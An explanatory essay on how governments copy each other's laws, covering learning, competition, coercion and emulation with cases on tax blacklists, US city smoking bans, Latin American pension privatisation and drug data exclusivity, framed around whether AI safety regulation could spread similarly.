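# How smaller states copy each other's regulation, and whether AI safety rules could spread that way

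## How a rule passes from one state to another

Governments often write laws by copying those of other governments. Venezuela, for example, copied and pasted Mexico's legislation to create its tax blacklist, an official list of foreign jurisdictions that a country treats as tax havens. Sharman (2010), in *Dysfunctional Policy Transfer in National Tax Blacklists*, found that the Venezuelan text still referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela also blacklisted itself.

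Political scientists call this kind of influence policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, write that diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's own decisions, sometimes through international organisations or private bodies. Their null hypothesis, the default that evidence has to overturn, is that each government decides alone, in response to its own economy and politics. Fifty countries having the same law is therefore weak evidence of diffusion, because governments with the same problem may have reached the same answer separately. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, stresses that diffusion is a process, and governments that watch each other closely can still end up with different laws.

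A government's reason for copying others greatly affects how soon it can adopt AI safety rules, meaning legal duties aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI models. Rules meant to prevent rare disasters produce few results to judge them by. This holds back a government that copies only what has worked elsewhere, but one that copies its neighbours for the sake of its reputation can act the year after they do.

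### Four routes

Most of the literature sorts the reasons into learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

A government learns when it adopts or rejects a policy because of evidence about the policy's results elsewhere. In the textbook version, it starts with a belief about what the policy does, held with more or less confidence, and revises both the belief and the confidence as results come in from abroad. The Swiss debate on smoking bans roughly followed this pattern. Italy had banned smoking in bars and restaurants with very little trouble, which surprised the Swiss because Italy had a reputation for weak enforcement. As Gilardi recounts, the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino then adopted a ban, several other cantons did the same, and eventually the federal government set minimum rules for the whole country.

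Officials can also learn the wrong thing, because they generalise from vivid cases and, as Simmons and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that they reach the truth. Some of what they learn is how policies affect votes. Gilardi studied cuts to unemployment benefits in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and found that right-wing governments were more sensitive to how such cuts had affected other governments' election results, while left-wing governments were more sensitive to the effects of the policy itself.

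Competition means adopting or rejecting a policy to avoid losing trade, investment or customers to another jurisdiction. Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise legal protection to each other's investors, spread partly through competition. A country that sells coffee to Europe becomes more likely to sign one when other coffee exporters to Europe have signed, but it has no such reason to follow countries that mainly sell steel to North America. Economic equals put this pressure on each other, so a small exporter may watch another small exporter more closely than it watches a great power.

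Coercion means that a stronger actor threatens penalties or offers rewards. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) gives the example of Turkey, which abolished the death penalty soon after the EU accepted it as a candidate for membership. Pressure can also stop a rule. American states sometimes forbid their cities to pass smoking laws, which lawyers call preemption, and the tobacco industry deliberately pursued such state laws to block local ones. Coercion is harder to prove than it seems because some governments welcome it. They may take a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) precisely because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

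Emulation is copying others to resemble them or win approval, regardless of the results. Between 1950 and 1970 all countries expanded mass schooling, whatever their ideology or level of development. Sociologists attribute this to an idea of what a modern state does, which had by then spread worldwide. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, call emulation imitation, and distinguish it from learning by whether the copier focuses on the other government or on what it did. A child who avoids a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

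### Copying upward and copying peers

Writers on emulation often conflate two kinds of copying that would spread a rule to different places. First, small jurisdictions copy large ones. Shipan and Volden's test counts a city as imitating when it follows its nearest bigger neighbour, on the reasoning that smaller places want the standing of larger and wealthier ones. Second, states copy those they see as their peers. Simmons and colleagues trace this to reference group theory in social psychology, which holds that people follow those they identify as peers even when they cannot tell whether doing so benefits them. States identify their peers by a common language, religion or history.

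Small states can copy a rule from a large state only if a large state has adopted it. They can also copy one another, which can begin with any respected member of the group and continue while the great powers do nothing. A study that reports "emulation" without identifying who was copied leaves unclear which of these happened.

States may also feel more pressure to adopt a rule as more of them adopt it. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose work on international norms Gilardi summarises, put the tipping point at about a third of potential adopters. After that, opponents of the rule have to justify their position, as its supporters did before. Election monitoring spread this way. Governments that meant to democratise invited foreign observers to prove it, and once enough had done so, a government that refused them looked as if it did not mean to democratise. By 2006 observers attended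 more than 80% of elections in countries without consolidated democracy, including elections run by governments that had reason to fear what the observers would report.

### Why the routes are hard to tell apart

Each route tends to produce the same pattern, in which a government becomes more likely to adopt a rule after its neighbours have. Neighbours are usually one another's rivals, peers and sources of news, and the same outside power often pressures several of them. When a nearby city bans smoking in restaurants, a council can study the effects, worry about its own restaurants and wish to look equally modern at the same time.

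The timing of adoptions doesn't settle whether states are copying each other either. The total number of adopters usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as fewer states remain without the policy. The share of the world's countries that were democracies followed such a curve, from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000. Many scholars treat this shape as a sign of diffusion, but governments that react to a single event with different delays can produce the same curve without ever looking at each other.

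Such an event is a common shock, and it is the main rival explanation in every case of apparent copying. Braun and Gilardi call the result "spurious diffusion". Their example is the spread of American legal style, which Daniel Kelemen and Eric Sibbitt attribute to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation within each country. The statistician Francis Galton raised the problem in 1889, when he asked how many of the tribes in a comparison of marriage customs had taken their customs from a common source. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a mathematical model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which they learn only from their own. The two models produce such similar patterns that, even without a common shock, much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting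 independently.

Copied mistakes avoid this difficulty, as the political science site Good Authority noted in praising Sharman's article. A shared crisis would not lead Venezuelan drafters to cite the Mexican constitution unless they were working from the Mexican text. Few laws contain such clear evidence of copying, so for the others researchers trace documents, interview officials or use statistics.

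### The yearly adoption model

The statistical approach starts from a table with one row for each state in each year. The entry is 0 while the state lacks the rule and 1 in the year it adopts. After that the state leaves the table, since it can no longer adopt for the first time. The quantity to explain is the adoption rate, *h*, the chance that a state without the rule adopts it in a given year. A common form of the model is

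log [ *h* / (1 − *h*) ] = *a* + *b*₁ × Peers + *b*₂ × Rivals + *b*₃ × Pressure + *b*₄ × Domestic

The left side is the log-odds of adoption, which is the logarithm of the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. Using the logarithm lets the influences on the right be added together. Peers is the number of comparable states that already had the rule the year before, and Rivals is the number of competing states that did. Pressure measures the state's exposure to an outside power that cares about the rule, and Domestic stands for conditions at home, such as wealth or the party in office.

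Each *b* is the change in the log-odds of adoption when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. That one-unit rise multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. For example, if *b*₁ is 0.7 and Peers counts the adopters among a state's peers, one more adopter roughly doubles the state's odds of adopting. This would raise a 5% chance of adopting this year to nearly 10%, and a 50% chance to about 67%.

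A positive *b*₁ means that states follow their peers. A positive *b*₂ means that they match their rivals, while a negative one suggests that a rival's adoption makes staying out more attractive, because a state can then take the rival's business. *b*₃ is positive if the outside power is successfully promoting the rule and negative if it is blocking it. *b*₄ measures the effect of domestic conditions. The baseline *a* is the log-odds when every other term is zero, and researchers often let it vary by year to absorb events that affect all states alike. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are all close to zero, researchers cannot reject the null hypothesis that states decide independently.

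Much then depends on which states count as peers. Researchers usually compute the variable as a weighted average of other states' policies in the previous year, choosing weights that reflect their theory of which states influence each other. To test whether geography matters, they can give every bordering country a weight of 1 and the rest 0. In a study of financial policy in 182 countries, described by Gilardi, Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins tried several sets of weights and found that policy changes spread both among competitors for capital and among countries with the same main religion.

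Shipan and Volden measured each route separately in their study of smoking laws in 675 American cities. They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living in cities with such a law. They measured competition by the population of nearby cities without a law, relative to the city's own, because diners might go there to smoke. The measure of imitation was whether the nearest bigger city had acted, and the measure of coercion was whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones. They found signs of all four. They also used timing to distinguish imitation from learning, since imitation should happen quickly or not at all, whereas evidence about results can influence cities for years.

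A direct measure of a rule's success separates learning from emulation better than a count of adopters does. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons had such a measure for investment treaties, which are meant to attract foreign investment, because they could check whether signatories received more of it. Other countries were more likely to sign in years when treaties and investment were most strongly correlated. Countries drawing on the IMF also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Competitors' signatures had the clearest effect, while region, language and colonial history, the usual signs of peer emulation, had no detectable effect.

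Without such a measure, researchers use proxies, and they have used similar ones for different mechanisms. Gilardi notes that many scholars treat the number of earlier adopters as the strength of a norm, and so as a sign of emulation. Sarah Brooks used the share of earlier adopters in a region to measure learning, and Scott Basinger and Mark Hallerberg used average tax rates across their sample to measure competition. Common shocks also remain a problem, because a yearly baseline removes the effect of a worldwide crisis but not of a regional one, which will still look like neighbours copying neighbours.

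### Disputes over the fourfold scheme

Braun and Gilardi keep most of the routes and ask what each one does to a government's calculation. In their model the value of a policy is its payoff, made up of votes and of closeness to what the government wants anyway, multiplied by its effectiveness, a number between 0 and 1. Let the old policy have payoff *U*₁ and effectiveness *m*, and the new policy *U*₂ and *n*. A reform attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *q*. The government attempts the change when

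*n* × *U*₂ − *m* × *U*₁ > *C* / *q*

Learning and competition both change *m* and *n*. In competition, for example, a neighbour's corporate tax cut may reduce the revenue from a high rate at home. Coercion changes the payoffs and can leave beliefs about effectiveness unchanged. Emulation has three parts. First, officials who meet in the same professional networks come to share norms about what works. Second, some policies, such as votes for women, become so normal that hardly anyone considers an alternative. Third, governments may adopt a policy because it earns approval or shields them from criticism. Braun and Gilardi call this symbolic imitation, and like coercion, it works through payoffs.

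Even a government convinced by good evidence that the new policy works better will therefore keep the old one if voters or trade unions would punish the switch, or if so many people can block the reform that *q* is tiny. Braun and Gilardi also doubt that coercion is diffusion in the strict sense, since it comes from above and diffusion is influence among equals, but they include it largely because other researchers do.

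Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, propose replacing the four routes with four motives, each with two pathways. They argue that scholars arrived at the routes inductively, drawing each from several strands of literature with different assumptions. As a result, they say, "learning" covers both a statistician working alone and a community of experts who agree on what counts as knowledge, while "emulation" has become the category for whatever is left over. The usual indicators do not match the routes, and geography fits all four.

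| Motive | Pathway within one policy field | Pathway across policy fields |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Governments exchange information about a shared problem | A foreign policy has side effects at home and forces a response |
| Rights and duties | A higher court or law demands compliance | An organisation makes membership depend on the change |
| Ideology | Cross-border coalitions share beliefs about the policy | Parties of the same family share broad principles |
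| Recognition | Experts single out a best practice | Public attention creates demand for a quick fix |

The eight-pathway scheme reclassifies some cases. The EU's conditions for new members, a standard example of coercion, become a matter of legal rights and duties because existing members have already agreed to the same rules. The scheme also replaces emulation with claims that a researcher can check. For example, a policy spread by party families should arrive after a change of government, while one spread by experts should arrive after their verdict. The criticism of the indicators is hard to answer, and Simmons and colleagues had already conceded that the lines between categories blur. But sorting cases into eight pathways requires drafts, minutes and interviews, while a regression needs little more than adoption dates and some data on each country, and most empirical studies still use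 the older four categories.

Venezuela's blacklist doesn't fit those four routes well. Sharman rejects learning, normative mimicry and market pressure as explanations, and argues that overcommitted policymakers responded to complexity and crisis by cutting and pasting. The closest match is the "quick fix" in Blatter and colleagues' scheme. Copying to save work is probably common in states with few legal drafters, and a yearly adoption model would classify it as whichever route it happened to resemble on the model's variables.

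### Exported rules and rules on paper

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. It happens *de facto* when firms apply an EU rule to their business worldwide, and *de jure* when foreign legislatures copy the rule into their own law. Only the *de jure* form is policy diffusion, because firms can follow an EU rule worldwide without any foreign government adopting it.

Compliance by firms can lead their home government to adopt the same rule. David Vogel described this in the United States, where California tightened its car emission standards in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, and manufacturers complied to avoid losing the market. He argued that firms that have already paid to meet a strict standard gain an interest in seeing their home government adopt it too. Trade can spread labour rights in a similar way. Gilardi reports that Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley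 and Aseem Prakash found stronger labour rights in countries that trade heavily with partners that protect such rights well. The effect was larger on labour laws than on workplace practice.

Symbolic adoption means passing a law without the staff, budget or will to enforce it. David Strang and Patricia Chang found a clear case in the International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. Braun and Gilardi's formula does not explain this behaviour well. If a government expects a new law to achieve nothing, *n* is zero and so is the value of the law, however much approval it would bring. Governments evidently value ratifying a treaty apart from its effects. Simmons and colleagues attribute this less to bad faith than to the power of a new international norm, which influences even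 countries that lack the means to live up to it.

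## Smoking bans in American cities

Few American cities restricted smoking before 1975. Over the next 25 years, the larger ones passed about 500 such rules. State governments sometimes passed their own laws and sometimes barred local ones. All four routes could therefore affect a single city at once, so smoking rules were a good subject for Shipan and Volden's attempt to distinguish the routes.

The study covered the 675 cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000 and recorded when each first adopted three kinds of rule: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes, such as fines for selling to minors. The data have one row per city, per year, per kind of rule, and the average chance of adoption in a row was 1.5%. They show when a council passed a rule, but not whether anyone enforced it.

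### What the variables counted

Shipan and Volden's learning variable is the share of the state's population already under the rule. It measures opportunities to learn, because nobody had measured how well each city's rule worked. They defend this substitute on the grounds that cities rarely repealed these rules and public health research had found less smoking and no loss of restaurant income.

The competition variable was the number of people in cities within 10 miles who were not covered by a restaurant rule, divided by the city's own population. Ten miles is roughly as far as people will drive to a restaurant. If a town sits beside a city five times its size and neither has a restaurant rule, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has far more customers to lose.

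The emulation variable was 1 once the nearest bigger city in the same state had the rule. That city is San Francisco for Oakland and Cleveland for Toledo. Detroit is closer to Toledo but is in another state. The model also controlled for conditions in the city and state, such as income, education, the state's smoking rate and whether the state grew tobacco.

### How strong each route was, and how long it lasted

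The table converts the coefficients into multipliers on a city's odds of adopting. A value of 1 would mean no effect.

| Change in a city's situation | Route tested alone | All routes together | All routes, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers 10 more percentage points of the state's population (learning) | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Uncovered neighbours rise by one standard deviation (competition) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
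| Nearest bigger city has the rule (emulation) | about 3 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| State has its own law (coercion) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| State preempts local rules (coercion) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When emulation was tested alone, a city was about three times as likely to adopt the rule if a bigger neighbour had done so. Adding the other routes to the model cut the emulation coefficient by more than half, mainly because of the learning variable. Much of the apparent copying of bigger neighbours was a response to how widely the rule had spread across the state. Studies that include only a neighbour variable probably overstate emulation for the same reason.

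Competition made cities less likely to adopt a smoking ban when their neighbours had none, because they feared losing diners. Shipan and Volden found no sign that cities went without a ban to attract diners from neighbours that had one.

In the last column, Shipan and Volden tested the expectation that emulation fades sooner than learning or competition. When they replaced each variable with its value from two years earlier, the emulation coefficient fell from 0.456 to 0.243, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

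This is suggestive evidence that emulation is short-lived, but it is weaker than "halved" implies. The two emulation estimates have standard errors of 0.155 and 0.175, so the gap between them is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either, and the study does not test the difference. The unlagged variable also stays at 1 in every year after the neighbour acts, so 0.456 averages the effects of recent and older adoptions. A count of the years since the neighbour's adoption would have shown the fading more directly. The Ford School of Public Policy's summary of Shipan's research, *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, mistakenly describes the copied policies themselves as short-lived, when they stayed in place and the neighbour's influence faded.

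Preemption had by far the largest effect, cutting the odds of local adoption by 94%. A city with a 1.5% chance of adopting in a given year would have a chance of about 0.1% under a preemptive state law. But the threat of preemption can increase local adoption. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass rules that would survive its preemption law, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. Cities tended to adopt more often where tobacco companies employed a larger share of the state's lobbyists. Shipan and Volden cautiously suggest that health campaigners turned to city councils when they expected to lose at the state level.

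### Small cities and large ones

When a bigger neighbour adopted a smoking ban, the odds of a city adopting one rose by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000. The estimated effect reaches zero at about 1.2 million people, but hardly any American cities are that large, so this figure is mostly extrapolation.

These percentages apply to a small baseline. If a city has a 1.5% chance of adopting a ban in a given year, raising its odds by 59% increases that chance to about 2.4%. If the boost lasted ten years, the chance of adopting at some point in that period would rise from 14% to 21%, but the timing results suggest that the boost fades sooner.

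Small cities also learned less than large ones. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered by a rule raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% for a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% for one of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference to large cities having larger and more professional governments. Learning still strongly influenced small cities. A one-standard-deviation rise in coverage, about 16 percentage points, would raise a small city's odds by roughly two thirds, slightly more than a bigger neighbour's adoption would.

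Fear of competition affected only smaller cities. If one of two adjacent cities of 50,000 people had no smoking rule, the other's odds of adopting one were about 4% lower. This effect disappeared when both cities had 147,000 people. The effect of state coercion did not clearly vary with city size, although a further analysis suggested that state action deterred very small cities somewhat more.

### Whether the nearest bigger city measures emulation

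The claim that small jurisdictions emulate more depends on treating the nearest bigger city as a model, but that city is also a convenient source of information. Its officials are nearby, local news covers its disputes, and people from the smaller city eat in its restaurants. Shipan and Volden accept that cities learn from bigger neighbours and rely on the statewide variable to account for it. But that variable weights residents at the far end of the state the same as those next door. If councils learn mainly from next door, the emulation coefficient will include some of their learning.

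The size results have the same weakness. A small city may watch one neighbour because it has too few staff to study the whole state, and in the data this would look the same as a greater tendency to emulate. The study does not report rerunning the model with the nearest *smaller* city, which would be a useful check. If that city's adoption had a similar effect, proximity would explain the result better than prestige.

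The study also doesn't test whether cities copy their peers. It uses the nearest bigger city, which may be ten times as large or barely larger, and leaves out similar cities with slightly fewer people. Asking officials whom they look to avoids some of this guesswork. *City Learning* (Einstein, Glick and Palmer 2019) used mayors' own lists of the cities they turn to for ideas. In an earlier Boston University survey, reported in *Mayoral Policy Making* (Einstein, Glick and Lusk 2014), mayors most often named New York, Boston and Austin, according to American City & County's *The most influential cities*. So mayors do look to large cities, but most would have to look outside their own state to find these three, and the smoking study's variable doesn't capture influence from other states.

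State officials seem more inclined to look to their peers. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviews work by Nicholson-Crotty and Carley, who asked legislators and agency staff which states they consulted on energy policy. Officials looked for states with administrative capacity similar to their own. Most of the pairings the officials named predicted adoption, even after the researchers controlled for shared borders and ideology.

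It is also uncertain whether the results apply to countries. American cities share a language, a legal system and national media, which makes copying easy. They are also legally subordinate to their states, so the 94% effect of preemption comes from a higher government removing their power to act. A foreign power can penalize a sovereign state for a rule but cannot void it. The closest parallel in AI policy would be a US federal law that barred state AI laws.

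### Disputes over measurement

*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2015) examined 114 articles and found that researchers measured emulation less consistently than any other mechanism. Some articles used joint membership of an organisation, while others used similarity, geographic proximity or the number of earlier adopters. Three used the policy's success, although that is the defining feature of learning. Measures of learning and competition became somewhat more uniform in articles published after 2008, but measures of emulation did not.

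The smoking study does not meet their standard for learning. They argue that a valid measure must include information on whether the policy succeeded elsewhere, and the share of a state's population under a rule does not. That share is closer to a count of earlier adopters, which many other researchers treat as a sign of emulation. If it measured emulation here too, the main conclusions would reverse, because larger cities would emulate more and the effect would last. The coefficients fit either reading, but Shipan and Volden's is more plausible for smoking rules because evidence that the rules worked was available and repeals were rare.

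Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, list adoption by leading countries among the accepted measures of emulation, which supports using bigger neighbours to measure it. They also expect emulation to matter more late in a policy's spread, when the number of adopters makes the policy look normal. This can be true even if the smoking study is right about timing, because one neighbour's decision may lose its influence within two years while the general pressure to conform keeps growing.

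A narrower concern is that the study pools three kinds of rule in one model. Pooling helps when adoptions are rare, but Matthews and Boehmke point out that its basic form assumes different policies spread in the same way. Shipan and Volden report that separate analyses gave similar results overall, although competition mattered more for indoor smoking rules than for youth access rules, as one would expect.

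Adoption dates also miss influence earlier in the process. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, studied how people debated smoking restrictions. Some of the arguments used in a state could be predicted from how common the restrictions already were in the states it tended to follow. People in a state can therefore pick up arguments from other states years before their own state passes a law, or even if it never does.

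### Later tests on American states

Later researchers have tested these ideas mostly on states, for which they have records of hundreds of policies. No comparable dataset exists for cities.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, analysed 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. They found no reliable evidence that population or income made a state adopt laws faster, or that larger states introduced more new laws. California introduced the most, but Texas and Florida ranked in the middle, and Connecticut, a much smaller state, ranked near the top. This weakens the assumption that larger states lead, but it does not refute the city results, because DellaVigna and Kim did not test whether small states follow large ones.

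Similarity between states was a better predictor of adoption. In every decade, states were more likely to adopt a law if nearby states had done so. Since 2000, the strongest predictor for a state under one party's full control has been adoption by other states that the same party controls. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a law introduced by California in 2000. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it was more likely to spread to politically similar states in the Northeast and on the Pacific coast than to nearby Utah and Arizona. This looks more like states copying their peers than smaller states copying larger ones, but DellaVigna and Kim do not claim that one state's law caused another's. Two states run by the same party may pass the same law because the party wants it, or because the same lobbyist approached both.

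*What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* (Mallinson, 2021) reviewed the wider literature, combining results from 507 statistical models in 185 articles. On average, states were more likely to adopt a policy if their neighbours had, and less likely if they were ideologically distant from earlier adopters. These averages may overstate both effects, because there were signs that researchers had left null results unpublished. For regulatory policies, the main influences came from within the state, where liberal citizens made adoption more likely and Republican or divided government made it less likely.

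Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, refitted the yearly model for 83 policies as they added each new group of adopters. At least 42 states eventually adopted each policy. Neighbours' adoptions had a statistically significant effect at some point for only 22 policies. The estimates varied widely until about 20 states had adopted, and for some policies the effect gained and lost significance even after that. Mallinson had seen this in his work with Hannah on medical marijuana laws, which at first seemed to spread between ideologically similar states. The pattern disappeared when they added later adopters.

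Mallinson and Jansa think AI laws are important enough to study while they are still spreading, but warn against drawing general conclusions from so few adoptions. Estimates based on the first dozen adopters may describe only the unusual governments that move first.

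## Pension privatisation and drug-trial data

Researchers have used interviews, drafts and leaked diplomatic cables, as well as adoption dates, to tell learning from coercion in two international cases. Latin American governments copied Chile's private pensions mainly because they believed the reform had succeeded. Many countries gave drug makers exclusive rights over their trial data because the United States or the EU insisted.

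### How Chile's pensions spread

In 1981 Chile's military government replaced a pay-as-you-go pension system, in which current workers pay for current pensioners, with private accounts. Each worker saves into a privately managed fund and retires on the savings and their returns. No other country followed for twelve years. Then, between 1993 and 1998, eight Latin American countries privatised all or part of their public pensions, according to *Reversing Pension Privatization* (2018), a brief by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

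*Theories of Policy Diffusion* (Weyland, 2005) compared four explanations for this wave: outside pressure, a desire for legitimacy, careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and mental shortcuts. Weyland interviewed officials and studied documents in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, and concluded that shortcuts explained the wave best. *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* (Weyland, 2007) describes three of these shortcuts, all well known from cognitive psychology.

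People who use the availability shortcut give too much weight to vivid information that is at hand. Helga Salinas, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to stem the pension system's losses. At a business conference she heard José Piñera, the minister who had privatised Chile's pensions, and decided that full privatisation was the answer. El Salvador had hired a Chilean consultant to advise on modest repairs to its public system, and he persuaded officials to privatise it instead. Neither government had surveyed the alternatives. European countries were developing "notional" accounts, which tie each worker's pension to past contributions but keep pay-as-you-go financing, and Latin American reformers barely noticed them.

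The representativeness shortcut leads people to draw firm conclusions from small samples. Chile's pension funds earned excellent returns in their early years, and its economy grew strongly from 1985. Many officials inferred from this one country's short record that private pensions were inherently better and had caused the growth.

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting point. Reform teams often copied their first drafts from Chile. Later political bargaining mostly changed how the private funds were run or whom they covered, but left the funds in place.

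Weyland's best evidence comes from comparing the five countries. Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru copied Chile most closely, although their small formal workforces and weak capital markets made the Chilean system a poor fit. They had few pension specialists, so economic generalists led the reforms and relied on Chilean advisers. The generalists also hurried, because officials seldom kept their posts for long. In Costa Rica and Brazil, experienced pension agencies considered more evidence. Costa Rica added a modest private scheme to its public one, and Brazil rejected privatisation.

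Bolivia and El Salvador also had presidents who already favoured market reforms, which could explain both their welcome for Chilean consultants and their close copying. The political scientist Covadonga Meseguer showed, in a study of trade liberalisation, that a perfectly rational learner would also pay special attention to neighbours and good performers, so geography doesn't settle whether officials used shortcuts. The case for shortcuts therefore depends on the interviews and on the options that officials never examined.

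There was probably some emulation too. Salvadoran officials had long thought of their country as "the Chile of Central America", which made them more receptive to Chilean ideas.

### How much the World Bank mattered

Many scholars reasonably credit the World Bank with the spread of private pensions. The Bank's 1994 report *Averting the Old Age Crisis* shaped the debate for years. Between 1992 and 2004 the Bank lent Latin American countries more than $3 billion for pension reform, and it made such reform a condition of many other loans. Private lenders often waited for the Bank and the IMF to approve a government's policies before lending to it.

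Peru shows how strong this leverage could be. Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 after promising to avoid drastic market reforms, but he broke that promise after the heads of the Bank and the IMF made their support conditional on orthodox policies. His government privatised pensions later in the same reform programme. The Bank also helped put private pensions on the agenda in Costa Rica and Brazil.

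Evidence from outside the region supports the same conclusion. *Reversing Pension Privatizations*, a longer ILO study, lists the World Bank, the IMF, the OECD and the American aid agency USAID among the supporters of most pension privatisations worldwide. *International Coercion, Emulation and Policy Diffusion* (Henisz, Zelner and Guillén, 2003) examined telecommunications and electricity reforms in up to 205 countries and territories and found that both coercion and emulation contributed to the reforms.

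The main reply in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform* (Weyland 2006) is that eight Latin American countries became seriously interested in private pensions between 1989 and 1991, before the World Bank began its campaign in 1992. In 1989 the Bank still considered the cost of the transition an insurmountable obstacle to even partial privatisation in Brazil.

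The Bank also had little success where it pushed hardest. It pressed Costa Rica and Brazil, which were reluctant, and saw no need to press El Salvador, which was already committed. In a yearly adoption model, the Bank's pressure would therefore probably have had a negative coefficient, as if it had discouraged privatisation.

Even poor borrowers refused some of the Bank's demands. The Bank wanted Bolivia to use the proceeds from selling state companies to cover existing pension promises, but President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada put the money into a fund that paid $248 a year to every citizen over 65. Peru's economy minister pressed ahead with private pensions while the Bank and the IMF were urging him to stabilise the economy first.

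The countries' own officials requested some of the pressure. Bolivian reformers asked their contacts at the lenders, "could you please impose this condition on us?" Peru's economic team used conditions it had requested to win over President Fujimori.

Weyland's dates are good evidence that the Bank did not start the wave, but they don't show that it would have spread as far without the Bank. The laws came after the Bank had begun to promote private pensions, and the Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank paid for many of the Chilean consultants' visits. Former officials may also prefer to remember a reform as their own idea. Most plausibly, governments first learned about private pensions from Chileans, and the Bank's money and advice then helped them act.

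### Eighteen reversals out of thirty

The ILO counts thirty countries that privatised public pensions between 1981 and 2014: fourteen in Latin America, fourteen in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and two in Africa. By 2018 eighteen of them had reversed the change fully or partly. The median time from privatisation to the first reversal in those countries was seven and a half years, calculated from the ILO's dates.

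But "reversed" covers very different changes. Nine countries ended individual accounts, while the other nine kept them and mostly reduced or froze contributions. Three of the nine that ended them (Venezuela, Ecuador and Nicaragua) had passed privatisation laws but, according to Weyland, stalled before carrying them out. The other six (Argentina, Bolivia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Russia) shut down a working system.

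Governments reversed course largely because of the transition cost. Once workers pay into their own accounts, the state has to find other money for people who have already retired. Argentina first estimated this cost at no more than 0.2% of GDP and later raised the estimate to about 3.6%. Bolivia's cost was two and a half times its projection. The early returns on Chile's funds had impressed foreign officials, but those returns did not reflect this cost.

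Most reversals came after the 2008 financial crisis, which cut the value of the funds and strained budgets everywhere. Because countries faced this shock together, the cluster of reversals is weak evidence that governments copied one another again. Some governments also gained a lot of money by reversing. Argentina moved $25.5 billion from private funds to the public system in less than three months. A government short of cash could want that money even if the private system was working well.

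The ILO concludes that privatisation failed, but it helped build the old public systems and opposed privatisation from the start. Twelve of the thirty countries had not reversed it by 2018. The closest copies did not clearly fare worse, since Bolivia had ended its private system by then but El Salvador and Peru had not. These figures show that a policy can spread on the strength of early results and lose support once its full costs arrive, but showing that copied policies are less durable would require a similar count for pension reforms that countries designed themselves.

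### Exclusive rights over trial data

A company that wants to sell a new drug must give regulators trial data showing that the drug is safe and effective. Makers of cheaper generic versions usually rely on those data instead of repeating the trials. Data exclusivity, also known as regulatory data protection, stops them from relying on the data for a set number of years. It can keep generics off the market even after the drug's patent has expired, or if the drug was never patented.

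*Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price per Kilogram* (Palmedo, 2021) compared drug imports in 42 countries from 1996 to 2010. Prices per kilogram rose 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points a year faster in countries with data exclusivity. Over ten years, that gap would make imports roughly a quarter to a half more expensive than they would otherwise be. Palmedo warns that the data can't firmly establish that exclusivity caused the faster rise, partly because customs records are a crude measure of drug prices.

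Before 1990, only 14 countries, all highly developed, had data exclusivity. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* (Michael, 2016) counted 60 more that had adopted it since. Many of these 60 had no drug industry of their own, so they could expect higher prices and little in return.

Michael used event-history analysis, which includes the yearly adoption model, to test whether countries became more likely to adopt exclusivity when they signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU. Both were strongly associated with adoption, even after he controlled for political and economic conditions. Countries joining the EU adopted exclusivity an average of four years before accession, because the EU demanded it during the talks. He found no support for the idea that learning, mimicry or international organisations influenced adoption.

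A statistical model can fail to detect learning if it measures it badly, but Michael also had documentary evidence. Leaked American diplomatic cables show that governments negotiating trade agreements opposed exclusivity and eventually gave in. EU accession papers show that applicants tried to postpone it for as long as possible. It would be odd for governments to resist like this if good results abroad had persuaded them.

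### When coercion gives way to other routes

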